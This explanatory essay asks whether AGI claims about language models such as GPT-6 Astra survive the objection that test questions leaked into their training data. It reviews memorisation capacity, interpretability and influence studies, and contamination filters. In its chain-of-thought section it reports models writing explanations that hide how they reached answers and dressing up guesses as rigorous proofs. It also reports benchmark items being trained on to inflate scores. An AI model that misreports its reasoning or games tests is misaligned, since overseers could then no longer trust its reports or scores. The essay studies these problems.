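# Whether AGI hype is warranted: training-data contamination as an explanation of what language models can do

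## The AGI claims and the contamination objection

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Several frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, have made AGI their stated goal, and in 2026 one of them began to say that it had reached that goal. Many critics answer that the systems, which are language models, only look intelligent. Language models learn from an enormous amount of text, much of it from the internet, and that text can include the questions later used to test them. A high score might then reflect little more than memorization of the test. Researchers call this problem contamination.

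### What the labs mean by AGI

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, and he closed the briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era" (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). Seven weeks later Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, put AGI two to three years away. Kanchwala, in *'It's Soon'*, reports that his estimate earlier in the year had been three to five years. Kanchwala also recalls that in January 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, forecast that AI would be "better than almost all humans at almost all tasks" by 2027 or 2028.

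Brockman's claim that OpenAI has reached AGI is compatible with Hassabis's expectation that it will take years more work, because they define AGI differently. *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) sets Brockman's claim beside OpenAI's charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is a standard of output, which a labour economist could try to measure. Hassabis means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. Kanchwala describes a test Hassabis has proposed, which is to train a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it derives general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

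OpenAI's leaders do not hold firmly to the charter either. At the briefing, Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (Siegler, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, 2026). The company has elsewhere defined AGI as AI that is "generally smarter than humans", and its chief executive, Sam Altman, recently dismissed the phrase as an "irrelevant marketing term" (Information Age, *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree*, 2026). Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, a chipmaker and major OpenAI partner, wrote that "AGI has arrived" with Astra. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) notes that neither Huang nor Brockman named a definition, a test or a threshold.

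Researchers disagree about what counts as AGI. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, argue that the term originally meant flexible competence across many environments, including unfamiliar ones. They cite a 2007 definition by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who equated intelligence with an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and they accuse later writers of weakening it. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, thinks AGI came years ago. He treats generality and skill as separate dimensions, so he considers the first large language models general even though they were barely articulate, whereas a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, reports this argument along with a much stricter standard from Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, who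 holds that a truly intelligent system should not need to take in the entire internet.

How much contamination matters depends on which of these definitions one uses. Under OpenAI's charter, a system that drafts contracts by recalling other contracts is still drafting contracts, and its reliance on memory is a fault only when a client brings something unfamiliar. For Bach, or for anyone who adopts Hassabis's 1911 test, a result is invalid if the system has already seen the answer.

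Whatever the definition, much of the public evidence consists of scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions that developers use to compare models. AGI Society lists scores for Astra of 97.6% on the top tier of FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, but 41.4% on AutomationBench and 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a broad academic test. Brockman emphasised ARC-AGI-3, in which a model must work out the rules and goals of unfamiliar environments without instructions. Astra scored 62.7% there with the standard test software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, called this meaningful progress towards generalisation but declined to call it AGI. Generalisation means doing well on problems that were not in the training data, so a score is evidence of it only if the model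 was not trained on the questions.

### How test questions get into a model

Developers usually train a language model in three stages, and test questions can enter at each.

In pretraining, developers gather a huge collection of text and split it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program then looks at the token that actually came next and adjusts the model's parameters, the many numbers that determine its output, to make that token slightly more probable. Written as a formula, training reduces the sum over all positions *t* of

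−log *p*(*x*ₜ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁),

where *x*ₜ is the token at position *t* and *p* is the probability that the model gave it after the preceding tokens.

Suppose the text is a four-option exam question followed by "Answer: C". A model that guesses blindly gives C a probability of 0.25 and gets a penalty of about 1.39, the natural logarithm of 4. A model that gives C a probability of 0.99 gets a penalty of about 0.01. The penalty is the same whether the model worked out the answer or memorized the letter, so an observer cannot tell from a low penalty which it did.

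*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) describes two ordinary ways that exam questions get into training data. Web crawlers collect a benchmark's own files from public repositories. They also collect blog posts, teaching materials and worked solutions, which reword a problem but keep its structure.

In the next stage, fine-tuning, developers train the model further on a smaller collection of requests paired with good responses, so that it learns to answer a question instead of just continuing the text. People write some of these pairs, and other models generate many more. The collection may contain benchmark items or imitations of them, and Reddy M and Karmakar add that some developers include test items on purpose to raise their leaderboard rankings. Quattrociocchi and colleagues argue that training on benchmarks, or on synthetic data that closely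 resembles them, has become more common as more money has come to depend on scores.

The last stage is reinforcement learning. The model writes several attempts at a problem and a grader scores them, for instance by comparing the final answer with a key or by running a program against tests. Training then makes the steps in the high-scoring attempts more probable. A test question can cause contamination at this stage even without a written solution, because repeatedly rewarding the right final answer is enough to make the model more likely to give it. Developers need many problems with checkable answers for this training, and benchmark questions are well suited to it.

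Contamination is the presence of test questions, their answers or equivalent material in a model's training data, at any stage of training. An exact duplicate contains the question word for word, apart from formatting. A semantic duplicate is worded differently, but its content is so close that a model that learns to solve it can also solve the test question. This is called soft contamination. Labs try to remove test questions before training, mostly by searching for matching strings of text, but this misses questions that have been thoroughly reworded. An algebra textbook does not contaminate an algebra test, even though it raises the score, because it teaches the method that the test is meant to measure.

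Some critics also accuse developers of bad faith. Computing's *Leading AI models accused of cheating benchmark tests* describes documents from Louis Hunt, a former finance chief of Liquid AI, indicating that downloadable models from Alibaba, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Mistral could output whole test sets verbatim. "It is impossible for them to not know," said Yoan Sallami, who runs another AI firm. Verbatim output is good evidence that the test was in the training data, but much weaker evidence of intent, since developers who gather text from the public web can collect public test files by accident.

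### GPT-4 in March 2023

An early and well-documented dispute over contamination concerned GPT-4, a model long since superseded. OpenAI released it on 14 March 2023 with a table of its results on human exams. It scored around the top tenth of candidates on a simulated version of the bar exam that American lawyers must pass. A week later, Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*. They had studied an early version of the model and argued that it could reasonably be seen as a first, incomplete form of AGI.

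Horace He, a software engineer, tried GPT-4 on some of the easiest problems from Codeforces, a website that runs programming contests. It solved ten out of ten from before 2021 and none out of ten recent ones. OpenAI had given September 2021 as the training cut-off, the date after which it added almost nothing to the data. If the two batches had been equally hard for the model, all ten successes would have landed in the older batch about once in 185,000 tries. *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks* (2023), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, reported that the model regularly solved easy Codeforces problems from before 5 September 2021 and none from after 12 September. This makes it difficult to attribute He's result to the newer problems being harder, because contest problems do not become that much harder in a week. When Narayanan and Kapoor gave GPT-4 only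 the title of an old problem, it also produced a link to the contest the problem came from.

OpenAI had anticipated the objection. For the technical report released with the model, the company's researchers searched the training data for the exam questions, rescored each exam without the questions they found, and published the lower of the two scores. The overlap made little difference to most exam scores, and the researchers found none for the bar exam. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that the search would have missed questions whose names and numbers had been changed.

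GPT-4 had evidently memorised old contest problems, but it could also write working programs for some new ones, so this exchange is not the simple exposure of the model it is often said to be. OpenAI had never boasted about GPT-4's performance on Codeforces. It had tested the model on recent contests and published a rating of 392, below the fifth percentile of human contestants. Bubeck and colleagues had assembled 100 problems that LeetCode, a site for practising programming interviews, posted after the model's pretraining. GPT-4 solved about 38% of them at the first attempt, roughly the success rate of the site's human users.

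### Three versions of the objection

People who say "it was in the training data" may mean any of three claims, which lead to quite different expectations about new questions.

On the *stored-answer* version of the objection, the model has memorised, in the strict sense, particular questions and their answers, and reproduces them. If this explains the scores, they should collapse on questions written after the training cut-off and fall when an examiner rewords an old question or changes its numbers. The Codeforces results fit this pattern.

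The *near-copy* version is harder to detect. The model has trained on so many variants of the test questions that it has learned a routine for each type. It will do well on new questions of the same type, so even a newly written edition of the exam might not reveal the problem. The weakness should appear on a related test in a different style. Researchers use the term "shallow generalisation" for gains that extend to unseen questions from one benchmark but not to related benchmarks.

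Quattrociocchi and colleagues put forward the *recombination* version when they discuss AI solutions to open problems collected from the mathematician Paul Erdős. A model could not have memorized these solutions, because nobody had found them yet. Citing the mathematician Terence Tao, they hold that such results come mainly from rapid search and recombination of existing techniques. Ben Goertzel, another of the researchers who established the term AGI, similarly complained to Musser that Astra works faster than he does but does nothing he could not do himself and lacks a creative spark. On this view, a model can answer entirely new questions, including famous open problems, if the necessary methods are already published. It should fail when the solution needs a concept that nobody has published.

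Recombination is not contamination as defined above, because it doesn't require any test question to be in the data. It is also the hardest of the three claims to refute. Much of human mathematics combines known techniques, and once a proof appears, a critic can nearly always find earlier work that resembles its steps. AGI Society recorded that, within days of the Astra launch, OpenAI disclosed that a still stronger internal model had produced a solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and that Astra had formalised and verified it. Testing the recombination claim against a result like that would require saying in advance what would count as a new idea. Hassabis's 1911 test does so, at least for one idea in physics.

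### What a contaminated test can show

Showing that a test was contaminated does not show that the model cannot reason. A model that has seen a question with its answer will probably get it right whether or not it could have solved it unaided, so its success is weak evidence for either conclusion. Proof that a benchmark leaked removes a reason to believe in the model's ability, but showing that the ability is missing requires a further experiment in which the model fails on suitable questions it has not seen. Even then, the result covers only questions of that kind. GPT-4's failures on new Codeforces problems were good evidence that it was poor at contest programming, but they were not evidence about its legal knowledge.

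The share of questions that leaked also limits how much they can raise a score. Let *c* be that share, *s* the model's accuracy on the leaked questions and *u* its accuracy on the rest. The overall score is *cs* + (1 − *c*)*u*, which exceeds the clean accuracy *u* by *c*(*s* − *u*). Reddy M and Karmakar ran web searches for 513 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark that spans 57 subjects, and flagged 13.8% of them because the results contained both similar wording and the correct answer. They give the reported accuracy as 74%. Even if models had answered every flagged question correctly from memory, they would still have needed about 70% on the others to reach 74%, so the leak could have added about four points.

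That limit is only as reliable as the estimate of *c*. Reddy M and Karmakar treat their estimate as a lower bound, since a search for matching phrases misses paraphrases and a search engine does not cover everything in a lab's training data. If near copies of every question were in the data, *c* would be 1 and the score would set no lower limit on the model's accuracy on unfamiliar problems.

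## Whether predicting text can amount to reasoning

Some critics regard a high test score as weak evidence of reasoning even when nobody can find the test in the training data. Training rewards a language model for predicting what people write, which they consider different from working out what is true. If they are right, leaked test questions are only the most obvious case of a weakness that affects every answer a model gives.

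Reasoning here has its ordinary sense of reaching a sound conclusion through intermediate steps that follow logically from one another, as John Pavlus describes it in *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (Quanta Magazine, 2026).

### The sceptics' argument

The phrase "stochastic parrot" comes from a 2021 paper by the linguist Emily Bender and colleagues. They described a language model as a system that stitches together sequences of words from its training data according to how likely they are to occur together, without reference to what they mean. "Stochastic" means involving chance, and the software usually picks each token at random, weighted by the model's probabilities. Since the model learns only from text, it never has contact with the things the text is about.

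This argument is about meaning and does not imply that a model will get anything wrong. A pocket calculator does not understand what a number is, but it can still add pairs of numbers that nobody has typed before.

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, calls what language models do "approximate retrieval". By this he means that a model produces something similar to the text that followed similar prompts in training, whereas a database returns the exact record requested. The result is often correct and may look like a plan or a deduction, but no procedure inside the model guarantees that it is correct. Experiments can test this claim, because renaming the objects in a puzzle should not affect a program that really plans. In 2023 Kambhampati and colleagues gave GPT-4 puzzles about stacking blocks, and it solved about a third of them. When they replaced the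 names of the objects and actions with unrelated words and left the logic alone, it solved almost none.

François Chollet, who devised the original ARC test, bases his argument on interpolation, which means estimating a value between known examples. Someone who knows only that 10² is 100 and 12² is 144 could draw a straight line through the two points. The line gives 122 for 11², close to the correct 121, but it gives 320 for 20², where the correct answer is 400. A neural network fits a far more flexible curve through a vast number of examples, so most ordinary questions fall close to some of them. Chollet therefore distinguishes skill, which developers can increase by adding data, from intelligence, which he defines as how efficiently a system acquires new skills.

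The most recent version is from 2026. Eddy Keming Chen and colleagues had argued in *Nature* that AI already has human-level intelligence, and Quattrociocchi and colleagues responded there with a lesson from psychology, that very different processes can produce the same behaviour. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without, and then sorted pictures they had never seen, but nobody concluded that pigeons were capable of flexible reasoning.

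Put together, the argument runs as follows:

1. Training rewards a model for producing the text that a person would have produced.
2. A system can do that well by retrieving and blending stored text, without carrying out the steps that would justify an answer.
3. Language models do it in this way.
4. Their correct answers are therefore not evidence of reasoning, and they will fail where the stored text runs out.

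The first premise needs amending, because reinforcement learning rewards a model for reaching the right answer whether or not a person would have written the same thing. The second is only a claim that something is possible, and the pigeons make it hard to deny. The argument depends mostly on the third, which is a claim about what particular models have learned and does not follow from the other two. The block puzzles support it for one model and one kind of problem.

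### What a model can learn by imitating

In *The Mimicry Trap*, the neurobiologist Giorgio Gilestro argues that a model's being trained to predict text does not show that it cannot reason. The training objective describes what developers rewarded, and a model may have had to acquire many different abilities to earn that reward. He compares the phrase "it only predicts the next token" to a description of the brain as cells that pass on electrical and chemical signals. The description is accurate, and no single neuron reasons, but it does not follow that people cannot reason.

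Experiments on small networks show that training on prediction can produce more than a store of past sequences. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a model only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it a board or telling it the rules. When they examined the numbers inside the trained network, they could read off the position of the pieces at each point in the game. Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a network to add numbers that wrap around like the hours on a clock. It first memorised its training examples, then developed a general method based on trigonometry with further training. Both tasks were tiny and had exact rules, so the results are weak evidence of how often this happens in a large model trained on internet text.

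Gilestro also accuses some sceptics of holding a position that no evidence could change. In what he calls the "mimicry trap", a critic who has already decided that machines cannot be intelligent attributes every success to imitation or contamination. He asks sceptics to name in advance a test that would change their minds, and to accept the same test for people. He adds that the contamination objection, if applied without limit, would also disqualify human mathematicians, because they learned by studying problems similar to the ones they now solve. He does not object to researchers checking a specific test for overlap with the training data.

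The accusation fits people who dismiss every result in the same way, but not Kambhampati or Chollet, who both published tests that a system working by retrieval should fail. Models have since become far better at such tests, and Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 bear on Chollet's argument more directly than its exam scores do. The comparison with the brain shows that the sceptics' inference is invalid, but their conclusion could still be true.

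Both sides of the dispute cite an experiment in which Edoardo Loru and colleagues asked language models and people to judge the reliability of news outlets. Quattrociocchi and colleagues, one of whom worked on that study, stress that the models gave confident verdicts on little evidence where people held back. Gilestro points out that the models agreed with expert ratings 85–97% of the time, while the people, who were not experts, did no better than chance. He thinks it perverse to call the better performance an illusion. But people often discuss news outlets' reputations online, so the models may have absorbed the verdicts from their training data, and the scores alone cannot rule that out.

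### How much a model can store

If a model could store its entire training set, retrieval could in principle explain everything it does. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measures how much models can store.

They trained small models on random sequences of tokens. Random sequences contain no grammar, facts or patterns, so a model can predict them better than chance only by memorising them. Each token came from a vocabulary of 2,048 and so carried log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits of information. A sequence had 64 tokens, or 704 bits, and a dataset of *N* sequences had 704*N* bits. After training, the researchers added up the prediction penalty, −log₂ *p*, over all the tokens. Measured in bits, the total equals the space someone would need to write down the dataset with the model's help. The saving is the amount memorised:

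*M* = 704*N* − ∑(−log₂ *p*).

As the researchers enlarged the dataset, *M* rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits for each parameter in the model.

At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters can hold 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. Morris and colleagues mention a model of this size trained on 15 trillion tokens. They put the training data at about 7 terabytes on disk, which is low, since plain text at four characters per token would take about 60 terabytes. Even the low figure is over 1,900 times what the model can hold. If the model spread its capacity evenly, it would have one bit, enough to store the answer to one yes-or-no question, for every 520 tokens, or roughly a page of text.

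A test would take up very little of the model's capacity. Suppose a benchmark has 500 questions, and each question with its worked solution is 800 characters long. The benchmark takes 3.2 million bits to store uncompressed at 8 bits per character. The model could hold 9,000 such benchmarks if it stored nothing else. If the questions are multiple choice with four options, the answer key is only 1,000 bits, equivalent to 125 characters of text, though the model would need somewhat more to recognise which question it is looking at.

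So a language model is too small to be a searchable copy of everything in its training data, but it has enough room to memorise a test. Gilestro reaches the same view by comparing the size of a 70-billion-parameter model, 140 gigabytes, with 4–15 terabytes of training text. He accepts that models do memorise individual benchmark questions.

Applying the figure of 3.6 bits per parameter to the 8-billion-parameter model is an extrapolation, because the largest model in the random-token experiment was 400 times smaller, with 20 million parameters. The figure also depends on the type of model and how it is trained. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) repeated the measurement on a different family of small models and found about 0.8 bits per parameter. At that rate, the 8-billion-parameter model could store about 0.8 gigabytes, still enough for almost 2,000 of the imaginary benchmarks.

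A popular test question is also much more likely to be memorised than an average passage of text. When Morris and colleagues repeated their experiment with real text, the models stored individual passages until they reached capacity. With still more text, they retained less about each passage and became better at predicting text they had not seen. One explanation is that a model without room to store passages separately has to use what they have in common. With enough text, models completed passages from the training data no more often than passages they had never seen, but the researchers had carefully removed duplicates first. *Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren and colleagues, 2026), a survey of theory about language models, cites work that identifies repetition as the main driver of memorisation, and other work in which models memorised text by combining passages that only partly overlapped.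 A well-known benchmark may appear on hundreds of web pages, in copies and near copies, so a model is likely to retain it.

### Tracing an answer through a model

A model's capacity limits what it could have stored but doesn't show how it arrives at a given answer. In March 2025 Anthropic published two papers that tried to observe this directly. As Willison explains in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, one introduced a way of tracing the intermediate steps between a prompt and a response. The other, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model Anthropic had released in October 2024.

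The activity inside a language model consists of long lists of numbers, and a single number rarely corresponds to anything recognisable. The researchers trained a second network to translate those numbers into "features", of which only a few are active at a time. Each feature tends to respond to one thing, such as the state of Texas or a number that ends in 6. They then calculated how strongly each active feature raised or lowered the others, and removed the weakest links to get a diagram small enough to read. The diagram is a hypothesis about how the model works, so the researchers tested it by altering particular features and checking whether the output changed as the diagram predicted.

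One prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model answered "Austin", and the diagram showed features for Texas between the features for Dallas and the answer. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". A memorised link between Dallas and Austin would not have produced that answer. The model had reached "Austin" by combining two facts, that Dallas is in Texas and that Austin is the capital of Texas.

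The researchers also gave the model the prompt 36 + 59 and found two calculations running side by side. One estimated the approximate total, while the other worked out the last digit, using features that acted like an entry in a table: a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together, "about 92" and "ends in 5" give 95.

This method does not fit neatly into either side's account. The last-digit table is memory in a fairly literal sense. But there are only 100 pairs of final digits and 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers, so a model using this method can answer sums it has never seen. It retrieves small parts and combines them by a procedure rather than retrieving the whole answer, and whether to call that reasoning is partly a matter of taste.

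However, the method captured only a fraction of the model's computation, even for short prompts, and a person needed hours to interpret the result. Anthropic's researchers reported that it gave them a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published examples that had worked. These examples show that a commercial model sometimes takes real intermediate steps, but not how often it does so on a long mathematics problem or on a benchmark question it may have memorised.

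### Which training documents affect an answer

Another approach starts from the training data and looks for the documents that made an answer more likely. The direct way would be to remove one document, train the model again and see what changed, but nobody can afford to do that millions of times. Researchers use an approximation called an influence function. For a document *d* and an answer *a*, the score is roughly

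*I*(*d*, *a*) = ∇*L*(*a*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*d*).

*L* is the training penalty, and ∇*L*(*d*) describes how the penalty on the document changes as each parameter changes. *H* measures how sharply the overall penalty curves in each direction, and its inverse corrects for some parameters moving more easily than others. The score is high when training on the document would make the answer more probable.

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied two models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. They asked each model 40 factual questions, such as the height of the world's tallest mountain, and 40 simple mathematics questions, such as the slope of a line between two points. They ranked 5 million documents from the pretraining data by their influence on each response and searched the top 500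 for the answer.

For factual questions, the researchers found the answer among the 500 most influential documents 55% of the time with the smaller model and 30% with the larger. For mathematics questions, they found it 7.4% of the time with the smaller model and never with the larger. This was not simply because the answers were missing from the data. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, answers to individual steps appeared elsewhere in the 5 million documents, but those documents ranked too low to make the top 500. The influential documents for mathematics questions tended to explain or demonstrate the method. For the larger model, all 20 slope questions had code or formulas for calculating a slope among their 100 most influential documents.

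The rankings also showed how widely the models applied what they had learned. A document that influenced one slope question usually influenced other slope questions with different numbers, but usually not other kinds of mathematics questions. Most factual questions had no such overlap. These results are hard to reconcile with the stored-answer version of the contamination objection. They fit the near-copy version quite well, because it describes models as having a separate routine for each type of problem. A pupil who has learned how to find a slope has much the same kind of routine, so the disagreement is about how wide a range of problems such routines cover.

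Ruis and colleagues acknowledge that their 5 million documents, containing 2.5 billion tokens, were only a sample of the pretraining data, so they may have missed a rare but highly influential document. They think this is unlikely for such elementary sums, and control questions that looked similar but needed no calculation mostly did not show the same pattern. They also acknowledge that they did not examine the fine-tuning data or test reasoning outside mathematics, and that models can still retrieve answers from contaminated data that appears often enough.

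A more basic doubt is whether influence functions find the right documents. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Under the Influence*, using small models for which they knew the correct result. They trained one model on a full collection of text and another on the same collection without the sentences containing a particular grammatical pattern or fact. If only the first model learned the pattern or fact, the removed sentences must have been responsible, and a good influence method should rank them near the top.

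For one grammatical pattern, up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked sentences were ones the researchers had singled out, but for facts the figure was at most 35%. In a model trained on Wikipedia, two-thirds of the top ten sentences for a fact mentioned only one of the two things it connected, for instance Paris without France. Most of the other high-ranking sentences for grammar were indirectly relevant, so the method does find relevant text. But when an answer is missing from a list of influential documents, that is weaker evidence than it seems that the model didn't draw on a document containing it. Ruis and colleagues' comparison between facts and mathematics is more reliable than its figure for facts or for mathematics alone, because they used the same method for both.

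*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) links training data to the internal components that form during training. It tests these links by changing the data and observing how the components change. This work could eventually help combine the study of training documents with the kind of tracing Anthropic did.

### Removing recitation from a model

If a model uses different parts of its network to recite memorised text and to reason, it should be possible to damage one ability and spare the other. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, tried this with OLMo-2 7B. The model's developer publishes its training data as well as its parameters, so the researchers could confirm which passages it had memorised.

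The researchers' method relies on curvature, which is how sharply the training penalty rises when the model's parameters change in a given direction. Averaged over many texts, curvature is high for changes that harm the model's predictions on many of them and low for changes that affect only a few memorised passages. The researchers estimated these averages from about 20 million tokens. They then removed the components with the lowest curvature from three of the model's 32 layers and retested the model.

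Before the edit, the model completed 99.9% of a set of memorised training passages word for word. Afterwards it completed 3.4%. Other abilities suffered much less:

| Task | Share of original performance kept |
|---|---|
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |
| Mathematics with a lot of arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Recalling facts from memory | 74–86% |
| Finding facts in a supplied text | 93–99% |
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |

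The last row shows that the model solved logic problems about as well as before, even though it had lost nearly all of its ability to recite text. This is difficult to explain if it solved them by reciting. Its accuracy fell more on rare facts than on common ones. It dropped by 78% on questions about who runs a company but hardly changed on some of the most familiar kinds of fact.

The damage to arithmetic is surprising, since most people would regard arithmetic as a clear case of calculation. In one word problem, the edited model wrote the same steps as the original model and correctly worked out that three cities had 20, 80 and 160 sheep, but then gave the total as 220 instead of 260. Perhaps a model of this size memorises many sums. Or exact calculation may depend on delicate components that few other tasks use, so the method misclassifies them as memorised text. Merullo and colleagues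 say they cannot tell which explanation is right.

The edit is also a poor test of the near-copy objection. If a model has learned a routine from thousands of variants of the same exam question, it uses that routine for many texts, so the routine's average curvature should be high and the edit should leave it in place. The experiment separates reciting a text from everything else, which could include both shallow routines and more general reasoning. OLMo-2 7B was also not a strong model. Even before the edit, it scored only 23.4% on the mathematics part of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Nobody outside the labs can repeat the experiment on Astra, because it requires access to the parameters.

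### Whether the written steps are the real ones

Recent models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, but this text may not accurately record how they reached the answer, so researchers still need to examine the model's internal workings. When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described the method taught in schools, adding the 6 and the 9 and carrying the 1. The researchers had observed it using a different method internally. It had apparently learned to explain addition from people's explanations and learned to do addition separately.

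For Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), researchers slipped hints about the answer into questions and picked out the cases in which a model changed its answer to match. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in its written reasoning only about one time in four, according to Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026). A remembered answer is much like a hint that only the model can see, so a model could recall the solution to a question that leaked into its training data and then write a plausible derivation of it.

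Planted hints are artificial, and the problem appears to be rarer in normal use. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Conmy, 2025) reports the results of asking models whether X is bigger than Y and, separately, whether Y is bigger than X. Some models answered yes to both, or no to both, and gave a reasonable-sounding argument each time. This happened at rates of up to 13% in commercial models, but only 0.37% in the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 and 0.04% in Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it wrote out its reasoning first. The experiment detects only flat contradictions, so it would miss a model that remembered the correct answer and invented the steps. The paper also reports that models used subtly illogical shortcuts to make guesses at hard mathematics problems look like rigorous proofs.

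Another way to test whether the written steps matter is to change them. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) did this and found that reasoning models were mostly robust to the changes, although the changes affected how efficiently they reasoned. The models may detect and correct errors, or much of the computation behind their answers may happen outside the written steps.

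Some newer models may be designed to do more of their reasoning outside the text they write. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a report that Astra uses a technique called "recurrent depth", which lets it work outside the usual sequence of written steps. If so, outsiders would have even less evidence in Astra's writing of whether it had solved a problem or remembered it.

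## Searching training data for test questions

If a developer publishes a model's training data, researchers can search it for the test questions instead of inferring from the model's answers whether it memorized them. Developers run a similar search before training so they can remove the questions they find.

### How developers filter out test questions

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) describes OpenAI's filter for GPT-3. The filter lowercased all text, ignored punctuation and looked for any run of 13 words that appeared in both a test and a training document. It deleted each match and a window of 200 characters around it. Because of a bug, the filter failed on long documents such as books. OpenAI's researchers noticed this when they analysed the overlap, and dropped several tests that turned out to be almost entirely in the training data.

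OpenAI looked for shorter matches when it checked GPT-4 in 2023. Its researchers removed spaces and symbols, picked three random 50-character stretches from each test item, and counted the item as contaminated if any of them appeared in the training data.

Neither rule catches reworded questions. MBPP, a benchmark of short Python exercises, includes the item "Write a function to flatten a given nested list structure." Flattening means turning a list that contains other lists into one plain list. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) found a training exercise that asks for a function to do this with a nested list of integers. Anyone who can do one exercise can do the other, but the longest run of words the two questions share is "write a function".

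The MBPP question has only ten words, so a 13-word rule applied to the question alone would miss even a perfect copy. It has 48 letters, so the GPT-4 rule would search for the whole question and find a perfect copy but not the rewritten one. Comparing the solutions would not help much either, because the MBPP solution keeps a stack of lists it has not finished processing, while the training example uses a function that calls itself.

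Developers have known about the problem for years. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023) showed that searches for shared runs of words often miss reworded test items, and proposed having a language model compare the most similar texts. Few developers have said they do this. Spiesberger and colleagues collected the methods disclosed for nine models, from GPT-3 to Claude Opus 4.5. Developers reported matching text for all nine, and only the Gemini 2.5 report also mentioned a search by meaning, without giving details.

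*K2-Horizon* (2026) reports that the developers of a family of open models searched the training data for runs of eight tokens that matched test questions, and removed more than 88,000 documents. The paper states that this search will not find paraphrased or translated test items. Even word-for-word copies still get into some models. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reproduces an output in which ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base answers one test question and then writes out the next ones in order, with their answers.

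*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a more thorough filter that NVIDIA uses. It shortlists training samples that resemble a test question in wording or meaning, and a language model then classifies each as a copy, a paraphrase or merely similar in style. In a trial on more than 10,000 altered versions of questions from two benchmarks, the filter caught 87.5% of those from one and 79.1% of those from the other, with a single false alarm. NVIDIA then applied it to the data for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which is much smaller than the data for pretraining. It removed 20,671 samples, which matched 6% of the questions in 30 benchmarks.

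### The search of Olmo 3's training data

In a study released in February 2026 and revised that November, Spiesberger and colleagues searched the training data of Olmo 3, an open-data model with 7 billion parameters from the Allen Institute for AI. They compared each test question with about 350 million texts, drawn from a 1% sample of the pretraining data and all of the data for the later stages. The 468 problems in their Codeforces benchmark alone produced about 164 billion pairs, far too many for a person or a language model to read, so they searched in two stages.

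The first stage used an embedding model, which turns a text into a long list of numbers, or vector, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The researchers measured how close two vectors *a* and *b* were by their cosine similarity,

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|),

which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For each test question, they kept the 100 training texts with the highest similarity.

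In the second stage, a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, judged whether each of these texts was a semantic duplicate. A text counted as a duplicate if its task was the same as the test question, or if its task was harder and solving it would also solve the test question. This stage was necessary because similarity is only a rough guide to duplication. Fewer than 1% of pairs with a similarity below about 0.35 were duplicates, but even above 0.8, only 60–85% were.

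Every MBPP problem and 76% of the Codeforces problems had at least one semantic duplicate in the data. For ZebraLogic, a set of 1,000 logic puzzles, the researchers found exact copies of at least 49.5% in the reinforcement learning data. They found nothing resembling MuSR, a benchmark of long stories that require several steps of deduction.

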